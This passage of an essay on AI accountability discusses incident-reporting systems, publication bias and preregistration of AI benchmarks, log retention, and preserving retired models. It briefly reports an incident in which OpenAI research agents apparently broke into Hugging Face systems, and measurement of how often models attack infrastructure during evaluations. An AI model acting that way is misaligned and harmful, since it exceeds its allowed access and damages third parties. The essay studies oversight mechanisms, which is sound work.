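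The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings. American law bars lawyers from using the Board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. A similar rule might make AI companies more willing to cooperate with an investigator, and victims could still sue.

The NASA system is good at revealing hazards but cannot measure how common they are. Its managers warn that the reports are voluntary and not a random sample, so the number of reports of a problem is only a minimum. The protection from penalties also affects what people report, because a pilot has more reason to report a mistake that somebody else noticed. Suppose controllers notice 1,000 altitude errors in a year and miss another 4,000. If pilots report 60% of the noticed errors and 10% of the missed ones, the database will contain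 600 noticed errors and 400 missed ones. Noticed errors would then make up 60% of the reports but only 20% of all the errors.

A similar system for AI would probably collect many failures that never reach a newspaper. Researchers would still need exposure data and a stable reporting rate to say whether AI was becoming safer. The system might also be harder to run than one for pilots, who usually know about a mistake at once. OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done.

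### Finding unpublished test results

Medicine has shown how much withheld results can matter. Drug companies have to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial results, including those they never publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files with what medical journals had published.

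| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA's files covered 74 trials, of which 38 (51%) were positive. No regulator holds a comparable file of AI test results, but there are three ways to approximate one.

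In preregistration, researchers announce which tests they will run, and how they will score them, before they see any results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published afterwards. Medicine changed in other ways over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole fall.

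Preregistration would be easier to cheat on with AI benchmarks than with drug trials. A drug trial takes years and involves hundreds of patients, whereas a developer can run many benchmarks privately in an afternoon and then "preregister" the ones that went well. Preregistration would work better with new questions that the developer hasn't seen. Public commitments can still help by making omissions visible. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

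Disclosing every run corrects for lucky results, because readers can average all the scores instead of seeing only the best one. But it is hard for them to know that the list is complete. An outside organisation can guarantee this if it keeps the questions on its own computers and logs each attempt. Arena already has such a log for the variants that companies test there, so it could publish the number tested without relying on the companies to report it.

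Independent testers can run and publish the benchmarks that a developer left out of its launch announcement. But their own choice of tests can be narrow, as the overlap between Epoch's benchmarks and the developers' showed, and they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

The three methods work best together. If a company had to preregister its tests, and an outsider ran them and logged every attempt, a missing result would be easy to spot. An auditor with access to internal files could look for private tests the company never registered.

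### What nobody can recover

A court cannot obtain a log that a system never made. Even in the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI had kept an enormous amount of material, the transcripts did not include the time of each action, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate the times from other evidence. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's actions, partly because the agents' software environments had reset during the test.

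Deleted logs usually can't be recovered, so it matters how long companies keep them. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short for harms that researchers take years to notice, such as a pattern of refused loans. A court can stop deletion once a lawsuit has begun. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation ended that autumn. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. Keeping all logs in case someone needs them later would have the same drawback on a much larger scale.

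The essay *AI Model History is Being Lost* (vale.rocks) points out that the public can no longer use the model with which ChatGPT launched in 2022. People can still read old papers about it, but they can't run new tests on it or check old claims. The essay argues that companies have little reason to keep retired models running, because they cost money and may embarrass the company. Johnson and Obradovich proposed in 2024 that researchers could pay for access. The essay objects that this would exclude people who can't pay, and that a company could still refuse a journalist working on an exposé.

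A retired model may still exist, however. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. OpenAI encrypted the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in and moved it to restricted storage. Wijk and colleagues could not question it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Locking away a model that has hacked another company makes obvious sense for safety, but it also prevents outsiders from testing explanations of what the model did.

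Even with the weights, researchers may be unable to reproduce a model's behaviour if they lack the software and instructions it ran with. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Someone who revived the research model in ten years with the wrong settings might conclude that it was harmless.
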